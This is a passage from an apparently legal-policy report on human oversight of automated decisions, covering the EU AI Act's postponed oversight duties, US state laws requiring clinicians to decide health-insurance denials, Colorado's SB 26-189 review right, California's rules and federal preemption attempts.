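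The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable. The rules for listed uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and the rules for products twelve months after. The dates that are now law would have been the latest start dates. The Council and Parliament both rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates gave companies certainty, but the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner, and they will not wait if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

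The delay drew opposing criticisms. European data protection authorities expressed concern in January 2026 about postponing the central rules for high-risk systems, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gained time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Banks welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

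Both criticisms have some force. Someone refused a loan in 2027 will lose a protection that the original Act promised, and a company that found Article 14 unworkable in 2026 will face much the same article later. Cuatrecasas does not list a rewrite of the oversight duties among the main changes.

In the meantime, the bank has a weaker duty under Article 4 to support its staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge they need to use AI in an informed way. Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It originally required measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as possible, but the amendment replaced this with a duty to support the development of literacy, without requiring anyone to guarantee a particular level. The Commission had wanted to abolish the duty for companies, but Parliament resisted. Member states can still adopt laws on employers' use of AI that protect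 workers better than the Act does.

Besides postponing Article 14 for AI in regulated products, the amendment removed industrial machinery from the Act's main regime and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. For most other regulated products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law provides equal or better protection. It can then limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act, potentially including Article 14. A medical device maker may therefore have to check both the AI Act and medical device law for its oversight duties.

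### Systems already on the market

The delay also gives companies more time to qualify for the exemption for existing systems. A provider that has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements. A software company could therefore launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and sell the same model to more banks in 2029. The exemption also covers deployers, so those banks would not have to appoint overseers under Article 26.

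How long such exemptions last will depend on what counts as a significant change to the design. The original Act's preamble equates such a change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as one that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Older systems never had this assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to them. Lenders, for example, periodically retrain scoring models on new data. If regulators treated such retraining as a significant change, few exemptions would last until 2030, but if they counted only a new design or purpose, many could.

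Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. AI components of certain large EU databases used for border control, asylum and justice have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in place before 2 August 2027, so they too may fall outside Article 14 on the test date.

### The unfinished oversight standard

The draft standard prEN 18229-3 is supposed to turn Article 14 into technical specifications. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it will probably help a software company more than a bank deciding how many officers to appoint.

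*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists an English draft dated September 2026, and Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, also classes the standard as under development. A standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote of national standards bodies. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, decided to let AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive. They would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

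If the standards bodies follow this procedure for the oversight standard, it could be ready before December 2027, but companies might have to work with a first version with known weaknesses still uncorrected. Publication would not by itself create the legal presumption of compliance, because the EU must first list the standard in its Official Journal. Without that listing, companies will still have to comply with Article 14, but they will have to show by other means that their oversight is effective.

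### Penalties and the prospect of further changes

A breach of the oversight duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and since July for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A software company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. The often-quoted figure of €35 million or 7% applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits office that appointed no overseers might not be fined.

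Between July and early December 2026, no EU institution appears to have proposed a second postponement. The Legal 500 article of 20 November advises companies not to plan for one, because the new dates do not depend on whether the standards are ready. The advice is sound as a reading of the law, but the original dates were fixed too, and legislators changed them less than a week before the duties for listed uses would have applied.

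The Commission could also narrow the duties without a new law. Article 7 allows it to remove a use from Annex III if the systems concerned no longer pose significant risks and the removal does not reduce the overall level of protection. Articles 14 and 26 would then stop covering that use, unless Parliament or the Council blocked the removal.

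## US laws on AI in health insurance denials

Six American states already require a person to decide on, or at least review, a health insurer's refusal of care before it takes effect, and four more will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU's main oversight duties, by comparison, will not apply before December 2027. The state laws cover refusals on medical grounds and mostly leave insurers free to automate approvals. They do not protect most people who get their insurance through an employer, because of a federal law on workplace benefits.

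### How an insurer refuses care

Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that a doctor get approval before providing a treatment. Insurers also review care while a patient is receiving it, for example to decide whether to pay for another week in a nursing home, and afterwards, when the bill arrives. These checks are called utilization review when they concern medical necessity. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is called an adverse determination.

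An insurer can also refuse to pay because the policy excludes the treatment. State laws on AI do not necessarily cover these refusals, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a guide from the health policy research organisation KFF.

Insurers have long used decision trees to approve routine requests, and newer systems learn from past claims to predict whether a request meets the criteria. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states and found that 84% used AI or machine learning, according to KFF. The figure covers many tasks, including disease management programmes, so it does not show how many insurers use AI to refuse care.

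### The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software checked whether the company accepted each test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors could reject claims that failed this check in batches, without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and was used to review inexpensive procedures that patients had already received.

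The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the predictions to stop paying for care that doctors still considered necessary, and that patients who appealed won more than nine times in ten. Very few patients appeal, so the success rate of appeals is not an error rate for all refusals. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

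In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In May 2026 KFF reported that the class actions over denial algorithms were still moving through the courts.

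The exact wording of the statutes matters because a law requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing in Cigna's case, where a doctor had signed every refusal.

### From "sole basis" to "only a physician"

The least strict of the common rules forbids insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) lets AI do the initial review of a prior authorization request, but not serve as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it on grounds of medical necessity. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) contains a similar clause. Neither clause specifies what else the decision must be based on, so an insurer could argue that having a clerk confirm the software's recommendation is enough. The word "solely" in the GDPR allows the same argument.

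Nebraska and Iowa each closed this gap elsewhere in the same statute. In Nebraska, a physician must make every adverse determination on prior authorization, although another clinician in a similar field may do so if the person requesting the care is not a physician. Under Iowa's comparable rule, which covers requests made from January 2027, the reviewer must practise in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor and sign a written statement of the reasons. The insurer must attest to the reviewer's qualifications.

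An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* provided only that AI could not be the sole basis of an adverse determination. The enacted text, *Senate Bill 444* (2026), is stricter. An AI system may not issue an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review in which a "clinical peer participates", and it may never supersede that clinician's judgment. "Participates" is a weak requirement, since the clinician might only advise a reviewer who has no medical training, but the software cannot refuse care that the clinician considers necessary.

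Illinois, Washington and California specify who may issue a denial. According to LegiScan's summary of the Illinois law, *IL HB2472*, only a clinical peer may make an adverse determination on medical necessity, even if the insurer uses an algorithm during the review. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) reserves such denials for licensed physicians and other licensed health professionals, but expressly allows algorithms to approve requests.

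California's SB 1120 is less clear about approvals. It reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which, read literally, includes approvals. But that provision refers back to a subsection that covers only denials and modifications, so an insurer has a good argument that software may approve care. The statute also makes the clinician easier to hold accountable. According to the text in AGORA, a written denial sent to a doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it.

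The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An earlier version would have banned using AI to deny care on medical grounds, but the final law does not mention AI. This wording may protect patients better in one respect, because an insurer gains nothing by arguing, as Cigna did, that its software is too simple to count as AI.

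The Texas statute, enacted as SB 815, appears to be the strictest. It bars an insurer's reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". This implies that a person must make the decision, although the statute does not name a human decision-maker. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) gives the same interpretation.

Texas law is less clear on whether software may recommend a denial that a doctor then adopts. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have forbidden systems to "suggest" or "recommend" a denial or to assist in making one. Legislators removed those words, which suggests that recommendations are lawful. But a patient could argue that a doctor who follows a recommendation has let the software make part of the decision. The law also exempts administrative support and fraud detection,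 and an insurer might describe a sorting tool like Cigna's as administrative.

### Disclosure and downcoding

Some laws require insurers to disclose their use of AI. Under the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), insurers will have to tell the regulator, doctors and patients if they use AI to review requests. The law also requires an individual to make every refusal based on clinical or medical necessity. That person must know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does, and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation. Trade summaries often group Utah's law with disclosure laws despite this requirement, and *AI health insurance laws* (2026), from the health insurance events company RISE, describes it as "the transparency approach".

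Indiana has a better example of a law that requires disclosure but not a human decision. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) requires insurers to disclose when they use AI "to make an adverse determination on a prior authorization request", which implies that AI may make that determination.

Indiana's requirement for human review covers downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. An insurer may not use an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless someone reviews the patient's medical record. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and a summary by RISE both describe the reviewer as a health care professional, but the statute requires only "an employee or contractor of the insurer", so the reviewer could be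 a billing clerk. Doctors and hospitals in Indiana likewise may not submit AI-generated claims without human review.

Illinois has a separate downcoding law for policies issued or renewed from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0568* lets insurers use software to find claims that may justify a lower payment, but not to bypass the information the doctor supplied. In both states, downcoding mainly affects what the doctor is paid for care the patient has already received.

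### Ten states by January 2027

The count below includes a state if a statute enacted since 2024 bars insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary until a person has decided the case or reviewed it individually. That person must be able to stop the denial. Disclosure requirements, downcoding rules and regulators' bulletins do not count. A ban on using AI as the sole basis for a denial does not count either, unless the state also requires this kind of human decision or review.

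| State | Requirement before a medical refusal | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California | A physician or other competent licensed professional decides | 1 January 2025 |
| Illinois | A clinical peer decides | 1 January 2025 |
| Nebraska | A physician, or in some cases a clinical peer, decides | 1 January 2026 |
| Texas | No automated system decides, even partly | 1 January 2026 (new and renewed plans) |
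| Washington | A licensed physician or health professional decides | 11 June 2026 |
| Arizona | The medical director reviews the denial individually | 1 July 2026 |
| Colorado | A qualified professional reviews the denial | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | A person reviews the case with a clinical peer | 1 January 2027 |
| Iowa | A physician or clinical peer in a similar field decides | 1 January 2027 |
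| Utah | An individual with relevant knowledge or specialist advice decides | 1 January 2027 |

The number of states where such a rule applies rose from two at the start of 2025 to four a year later and six in July 2026, and will reach ten in January 2027. A stricter count would leave out Arizona, Colorado and Georgia, because their laws require a person to review the denial but don't expressly require that person to make it. The entry for Colorado's HB 1139 relies on RISE's summary.

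Other lists are longer because they include more kinds of law. KFF's map of state laws on AI in prior authorization and claims review includes laws on disclosure, audits and the use of individual patient data. It covers laws enacted by 28 April 2026, a week before Georgia's became law. RISE counts more than a dozen states.

Alabama appears on such lists, but sources differ on what its law requires. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that AI cannot be the only decision-maker there. The relevant passage of the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* requires AI to base its determinations on the patient's own history and circumstances, which is a rule about the software's inputs. Even as Becker's describes it, the law would fall short of the standard used here.

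RISE also lists Connecticut. However, Golvala (2026) reports in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* that the rules the state announced in September 2026 cover health plans for state employees, and that its comptroller was still asking legislators to extend similar rules to all state-regulated plans. Maryland is a stronger candidate for an eleventh place in the table. Its 2025 law adopted the federal standards for private Medicare plans, according to Silverboard and colleagues, but whether it belongs there depends on how far it also gives the final decision to a clinician.

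The count is also a minimum because some states required clinicians to make denials on medical grounds long before insurers used machine learning. California did so before SB 1120. In these states, the newer laws mainly confirm that software cannot replace the clinician.

### Medicare, Medicaid and the WISeR pilot

Federal rules govern Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers such as UnitedHealth provide the coverage. Regulations issued in 2023 bar these insurers from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and require a health care professional to review any denial for lack of medical necessity, as KFF explains.

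Guidance from February 2024 applied the first rule to tools like nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The government proposed further rules on bias in 2024, but the Trump administration did not adopt them.

Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people with low incomes, has an older rule that does not mention AI. Where private companies manage the coverage, federal regulations require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service. In every state where private insurers run the coverage, both federal programmes require a person to take part in any denial on medical grounds.

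Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has historically required little prior authorization. The WISeR pilot, which began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031, is changing that for selected services in six states. The government has hired technology companies to review requests with AI, and says that licensed clinicians must make any decision not to pay. But the companies receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care, which gives them a reason to refuse requests. Nebraska's law forbids paying reviewers based on how many requests they deny. Arizona, Texas and Washington are in the pilot, but their own rules on refusals do not apply to traditional Medicare.

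### The gap for employer plans

The largest gap in the state laws comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on workplace pensions and benefits. Many employers, especially large ones, pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, according to KFF, and it expects ERISA to override state rules on AI in claims review.

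California's SB 1120 requires a clinician to make the decision when an employer has bought an insurance policy, but it probably does not apply to self-funded plans. Two workers with different employers could therefore receive the same refusal from the same insurer and have different rights. State legislators cannot close this gap, because only Congress can change ERISA.

Workers in self-funded plans still have some protection under federal law. ERISA entitles them to a "full and fair" review of a refused claim. When they appeal a refusal that rests on medical judgment, someone other than the original decision-maker must consider the appeal and consult a health professional. They can also take many medical disputes to an independent outside reviewer. The Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA, has not explained what "full and fair" means when a plan uses AI.

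The Department of Labor has challenged automated denials under existing rules. KFF describes a case against a large plan administrator that had allegedly denied claims in bulk without assessing each claim's medical necessity. The administrator settled and set up a fund to compensate patients. The settlement shows that the department can use ERISA against mass denials, but it sets no legal precedent.

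### How much review is enough

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, objects that these laws rarely specify how much human review is enough. None of the ten statutes in the table is known to set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per day, so reviewers could rubber-stamp AI denials.

Several statutes do regulate the content of the review. California and Washington require the clinician to consider the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation, which is impossible in 1.2 seconds. Arizona's word "individually" seems to rule out signing refusals in batches. Iowa's reviewers must put their names to specific reasons, and the requesting doctor can demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days. These duties make a careless refusal riskier, although an insurer could still use software to draft the reasons.

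Regulators can also look for signs of perfunctory review. Texas and Nebraska can audit insurers' systems at any time. Washington will collect figures on denials made with the help of AI, and Maryland requires quarterly reports and lets its insurance commissioner investigate sharp increases in denials. Regulators can use these powers only if they have the staff and expertise. A 2026 bill in the Louisiana Legislature would have presumed a denial invalid if AI had materially contributed to it, unless the insurer could show that it had reached the decision independently through documented clinical judgment.

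Schwarcz's objection is strongest against laws like Georgia's, which require a clinician to participate but don't describe what the clinician must do. It is weaker against Arizona's and California's laws, under which a patient could point to a specific duty that the reviewer neglected, although someone would still have to obtain the records and prove it. Separately, even a conscientious reviewer might miss the software's mistakes because of automation bias.

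Many of the new state laws are also too narrow to have covered either of the two cases that drew the most attention to the issue. The clinician rules in Iowa, Nebraska, Utah and Washington apply to prior authorization, but Cigna's doctors were rejecting bills for care that patients had already received. UnitedHealth's patients were in Medicare Advantage, which is subject to federal rules.

### The insurers' objections

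Insurers argue that the laws address a problem that hardly exists, because clinicians already make the denials that involve medical judgment. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review such denials. If they keep the pledge, the laws should cost them little. But the pledge is voluntary, and the Cigna report described doctors already signing the denials. A statute at least lets a regulator investigate and, in states such as California, impose penalties.

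They also object to having different rules in each state and would prefer a national standard. RISE describes a growing patchwork of disclosure formats, audits and reporting schedules for companies operating in several states. The complaint is fair about paperwork, but an insurer could meet the central duty almost everywhere by having a clinician in the relevant specialty examine each file, make any decision to deny coverage and sign the reasons. A national standard could also cover self-funded employer plans, which states cannot regulate, but it might be weaker than the state laws it replaced.

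Another worry is that broad definitions of AI and algorithms cover ordinary software and could slow decisions that benefit patients. California's rule covers any "software tool" used in these reviews, and Texas covers any algorithm that uses data to recommend a decision. Most of the laws reduce this risk by restricting only unfavourable decisions. Insurers that must pay a doctor to refuse a request but can approve it automatically also have a small financial reason to approve it.

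### Support in both parties

The laws passed easily in both Democratic and Republican states. Democrats control the legislatures in California, Colorado, Illinois and Washington, and Republicans control them in Arizona, Georgia, Iowa, Texas and Utah. Nebraska's single chamber is officially nonpartisan but has a Republican majority. Washington's bill passed the Senate 49–0 and the House 94–0, and the Texas bill passed 30–0 and 116–13. Nebraska's passed 46–2 (BillSponsor, *Nebraska Legislature Bill 77*, 2025), and Iowa's passed unanimously (InsuranceNewsNet, *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds*). Georgia's bill had sponsors from both parties (BillTrack50, 2026).

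Doctors are probably a large part of the explanation. They dislike prior authorization whatever their politics, and their associations are influential in state capitals. In Texas, a Republican senator and physician sponsored the bill, and the Texas Medical Association backed it. Iowa's medical society praised that state's law for reducing barriers to care. The AI clauses in Iowa, Nebraska and Utah are short passages in longer laws about deadlines, forms and appeals, so legislators could vote for them without taking a position on AI regulation in general.

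Politicians also gave different reasons for similar rules. The Democratic sponsor in Washington argued that only physicians should have the power to deny care because they have sworn to do no harm, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). In Indiana, a Republican sponsor presented the downcoding law as a response to high health care costs and medical debt, according to Indiana House Republicans' *Governor ceremonially signs Rep. McGuire's legislation to help Hoosiers with medical debt*.

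Insurers sometimes cooperated. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law* describes how the company worked with the state's hospital and medical associations to reach a consensus on the bill. Consensus was easier to reach because the law let insurers keep using AI for most of their work and required a physician only for refusals. With majorities this large, a state legislature is unlikely to repeal its rule before 2030. The more serious threat is that Congress will override the state laws.

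## Colorado's law on consequential decisions and the federal attempt to override state laws

The state laws on health insurance each govern one kind of decision, but Colorado has attempted a single law for decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and other necessities. It enacted the first version in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had applied to anyone. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers decisions from 1 January 2027 onwards and lets people who receive an unfavourable decision ask for human review. Meanwhile, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws in general.

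### From the 2024 act to SB 26-189

Governor Jared Polis signed the original act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024. Boudjalis writes in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* that it made Colorado the first American state with comprehensive AI legislation. Polis had reservations when he signed it, and in 2025 he called a special session of the legislature partly to amend it. Legislators could agree only to postpone the act until 30 June 2026. The governor's working group on AI then drafted a replacement.

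The replacement passed quickly after a federal court suspended enforcement of the old act on 27 April 2026. Sponsors introduced the bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly recorded votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House.

SB 26-189 dropped the duty of developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also dropped requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. Those duties were meant to prevent bad decisions, while most of what remains helps people respond to one through an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review.

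The 2024 act required human review on appeal if it was "technically feasible", whereas the new law requires it only as far as is commercially reasonable, so a company can now cite cost as a reason not to provide it. But the new law defines meaningful human review, which the old one did not. It also applies to small businesses, which the 2024 act exempted, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

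### A human decision-maker does not exempt the company

Colorado's law covers any tool that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person has the final say. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. If a Denver property company uses software to score rental applicants, and the scores meet this test, the law applies even when an employee reviews the scores and decides. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same company could argue that the decision was not solely automated. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) concludes that Colorado has no general exception for companies whose staff review each output.

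The attorney general's rules make the property company's position harder still. Under the version adopted in November 2026, a score or ranking of a person is presumed to influence the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the process (Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). The company could rebut this presumption with evidence. An October draft listed relevant factors, including whether the employee had consulted the score, had independently analysed substantial primary evidence, and had the expertise and authority to decide differently.

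A company therefore couldn't escape the law by adding a nominal reviewer. It would have to prove that the software hardly affected its decisions, and few companies will want to prove that about a tool they pay for. The law doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader, provided that they don't also score, rank or recommend.

### The five parts of a meaningful review

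Suppose the company refuses an applicant because her file contains an eviction case that involved someone else with the same name. If she asks for a review, the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) determines what the reviewer must have and do.

The company must designate someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. An employee who could only forward a complaint to a manager would not qualify. The first draft of the attorney general's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, set strict conditions for this review. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the result, and the company had to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

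The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". For the applicant, that means the court record of the eviction case, which would show a date of birth or address that isn't theirs. Rereading the score or the screening company's summary would not be enough. The word "available" probably means the reviewer does not have to investigate at length, but under the August draft, applicants could submit evidence with their request.

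The statute requires only that the reviewer be trained to conduct the review. The August draft specified training in accurate and objective decision-making, the information the tool considers, and the relevant field, which here would be tenancy records.

The rule against defaulting to the output is the most direct attempt in any of the American laws to prohibit automation bias. It is also the hardest part to enforce, because a reviewer who defers to a score and one who independently agrees with it reach the same result. The August draft tried to make the difference visible by requiring reviewers to give reasons specific to the evidence. They could not just recite the tool's general logic. The company also had to keep a written justification and timestamps for each review. Timestamps showing reviews as quick as those reported at Cigna would be strong evidence against the company.

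The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The software's developer must supply much of this information, along with instructions for human review, but need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The reviewer might therefore learn that rental history was a principal factor, but not how many points the eviction took off the score.

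The draft rules also limited the use of software in the review. In August the Department of Law proposed that automated decision-making technology could not assist at all. The October draft allowed simpler tools that only summarise, organise or present information, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). That is a sensible concession to busy reviewers, but a reviewer who reads an AI summary that omits the mismatched date of birth could satisfy most of the formal requirements and still miss the error.

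An example in the August draft seems inconsistent with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence where it is relevant and available. In the example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. Under that approach, a reviewer could treat the software's result as justified because the software worked correctly.

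### How long the rejected tenant might wait

Nobody reviews the applicant's case unless she asks, and she can ask only after an adverse outcome. If the company refuses her on 1 March 2027, it has 30 days, until 31 March, to tell her in plain language what it decided, what part the software played and what her rights are. It does not have to contact her individually before the decision, because a prominent public notice that it uses such software is enough.

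The August draft would have required the company to give the principal reasons for refusing her. The October draft removed that as a separate requirement, so she might have to request her personal data to discover the eviction case. The company would have 45 days to respond, so she might not see the error until 15 May. A review could then take another 45 days, until 29 June. She could request both at once, but then she could not point the reviewer to the mistake.

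By the end of June, the company would probably have let the flat to someone else, since the statute does not require it to keep the flat empty. The August draft would have suspended an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which could have helped a sitting tenant with an expiring lease more than it would have helped a new applicant. The review right works better for decisions that a company can reverse, such as a loan refusal, than for competition over a single home or job.

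Correcting the eviction record should be easier. Under the August draft, if the company got the record from a third party and had no documents to support it, the applicant's word would be enough to establish that the record was wrong. The company would then have to repeat the decision with the correct data, but she could not demand a higher score, because the statute excludes scores, predictions and opinions from correction.

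The company might refuse a review as commercially unreasonable. Under the adopted rules, it must prove this with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Relevant factors include the harm to the consumer, the cost and feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. Checking one court record costs little, so the property company would struggle to justify a refusal. An employer facing review requests from 400 rejected applicants would have a better case.

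The drafts also presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the decision caused a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". In one of the August draft's examples, the presumption applied to a low-income tenant who lost an existing home. An applicant who could rent elsewhere would have a weaker claim to it. SIFMA (2026), a trade body for lenders, asked the department to limit the phrase to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to state that it did not cover lending.

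### Who is exempt and who enforces the law

The statute lists seven fields, but its exemptions exclude much of insurance, health care and government services. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and discrimination. Most health care providers and health plans are exempt except as employers, although a separate law requires professional review of health insurance denials. In October 2026 the Department of Law said that the act does not apply to state and local governments, even though the list includes "essential government services and public benefits". The review right will therefore matter most in employment, housing, lending and private education.

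Within those fields, only the attorney general can enforce the act. A rejected tenant cannot sue the company under it, but may still have a claim under older laws, such as those against discrimination. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $20,000. Before suing, the attorney general must normally notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem, unless the problem cannot be fixed or the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

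That grace period ends on 1 January 2030, so the law will become slightly stricter on the date this report uses to test whether mandates apply. But for the first budget year, the legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 to enforce it, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. Enforcement will depend on complaints and on a few large cases. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many grace periods it has offered, so the public will see whether it is using its powers.

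### Rules adopted, enforcement suspended

The attorney general's office proposed its rules in August 2026, redrafted them in October to take account of more than sixty comments, held a hearing on 26 October, and adopted them on 19 November. They were not yet final in early December. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules become final 20 days after publication, which follows a formal opinion from the attorney general. To be final on 1 January, they must be published by 12 December.

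A court order in xAI's lawsuit, described below, separately restricts enforcement. The company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until 17 December, to ask the court to block the new act. The attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The review right would therefore be legally binding in early 2027 but not yet enforceable.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked that companies have at least twelve months to adjust after the final rules are published. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind future decisions. The objection has some force because Attorney General Phil Weiser leaves office in January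 2027 after two terms. The Chamber also complained that the department had published no estimate of the costs.

### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy agency has written rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover many of the same fields as Colorado's law, but not insurance or public benefits. Unlike Colorado's law, they exempt smaller businesses. A company is covered if it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

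California's rules differ mainly in that they apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A recruiter who accepts every ranking unread would not count as involved, so the employer would have to comply with the rules.

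If the recruiter passes, California's rules on these decisions no longer apply to the employer, but Colorado's probably still do. Like the GDPR, California's rules reward companies for involving a competent person before the decision, whereas Colorado's let the applicant request a review afterwards whether or not a person was involved. Neither approach protects everyone, because California's rules give no right of appeal to an applicant whose recruiter read the file and made a mistake, and Colorado's give a review only to applicants who ask for one.

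Where California's rules apply, the business must let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An opt-out is stronger than anything in Colorado's law because a human makes the decision from the start. But the business may offer only the appeal, and employers and schools need not offer either option if the tool only assesses people's ability to do the job or course and does not unlawfully discriminate.

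### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, but a president cannot do so alone. Since 2025 there have been several attempts to use congressional or presidential power against state AI laws, and they differ greatly in how much they would affect human oversight.

The broadest federal attempt was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would almost certainly have covered a duty to review a landlord's automated refusals, and it might have covered California's rule that a clinician decide on medical necessity. Governor Polis supported the moratorium, although it would have suspended Colorado's law, which he had signed. Forty attorneys general opposed it, including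 Colorado's. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also commissioned proposals for federal legislation and a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, but it did not itself cancel any state law. It criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name because the administration thought the act's rules on discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. It did not target human review.

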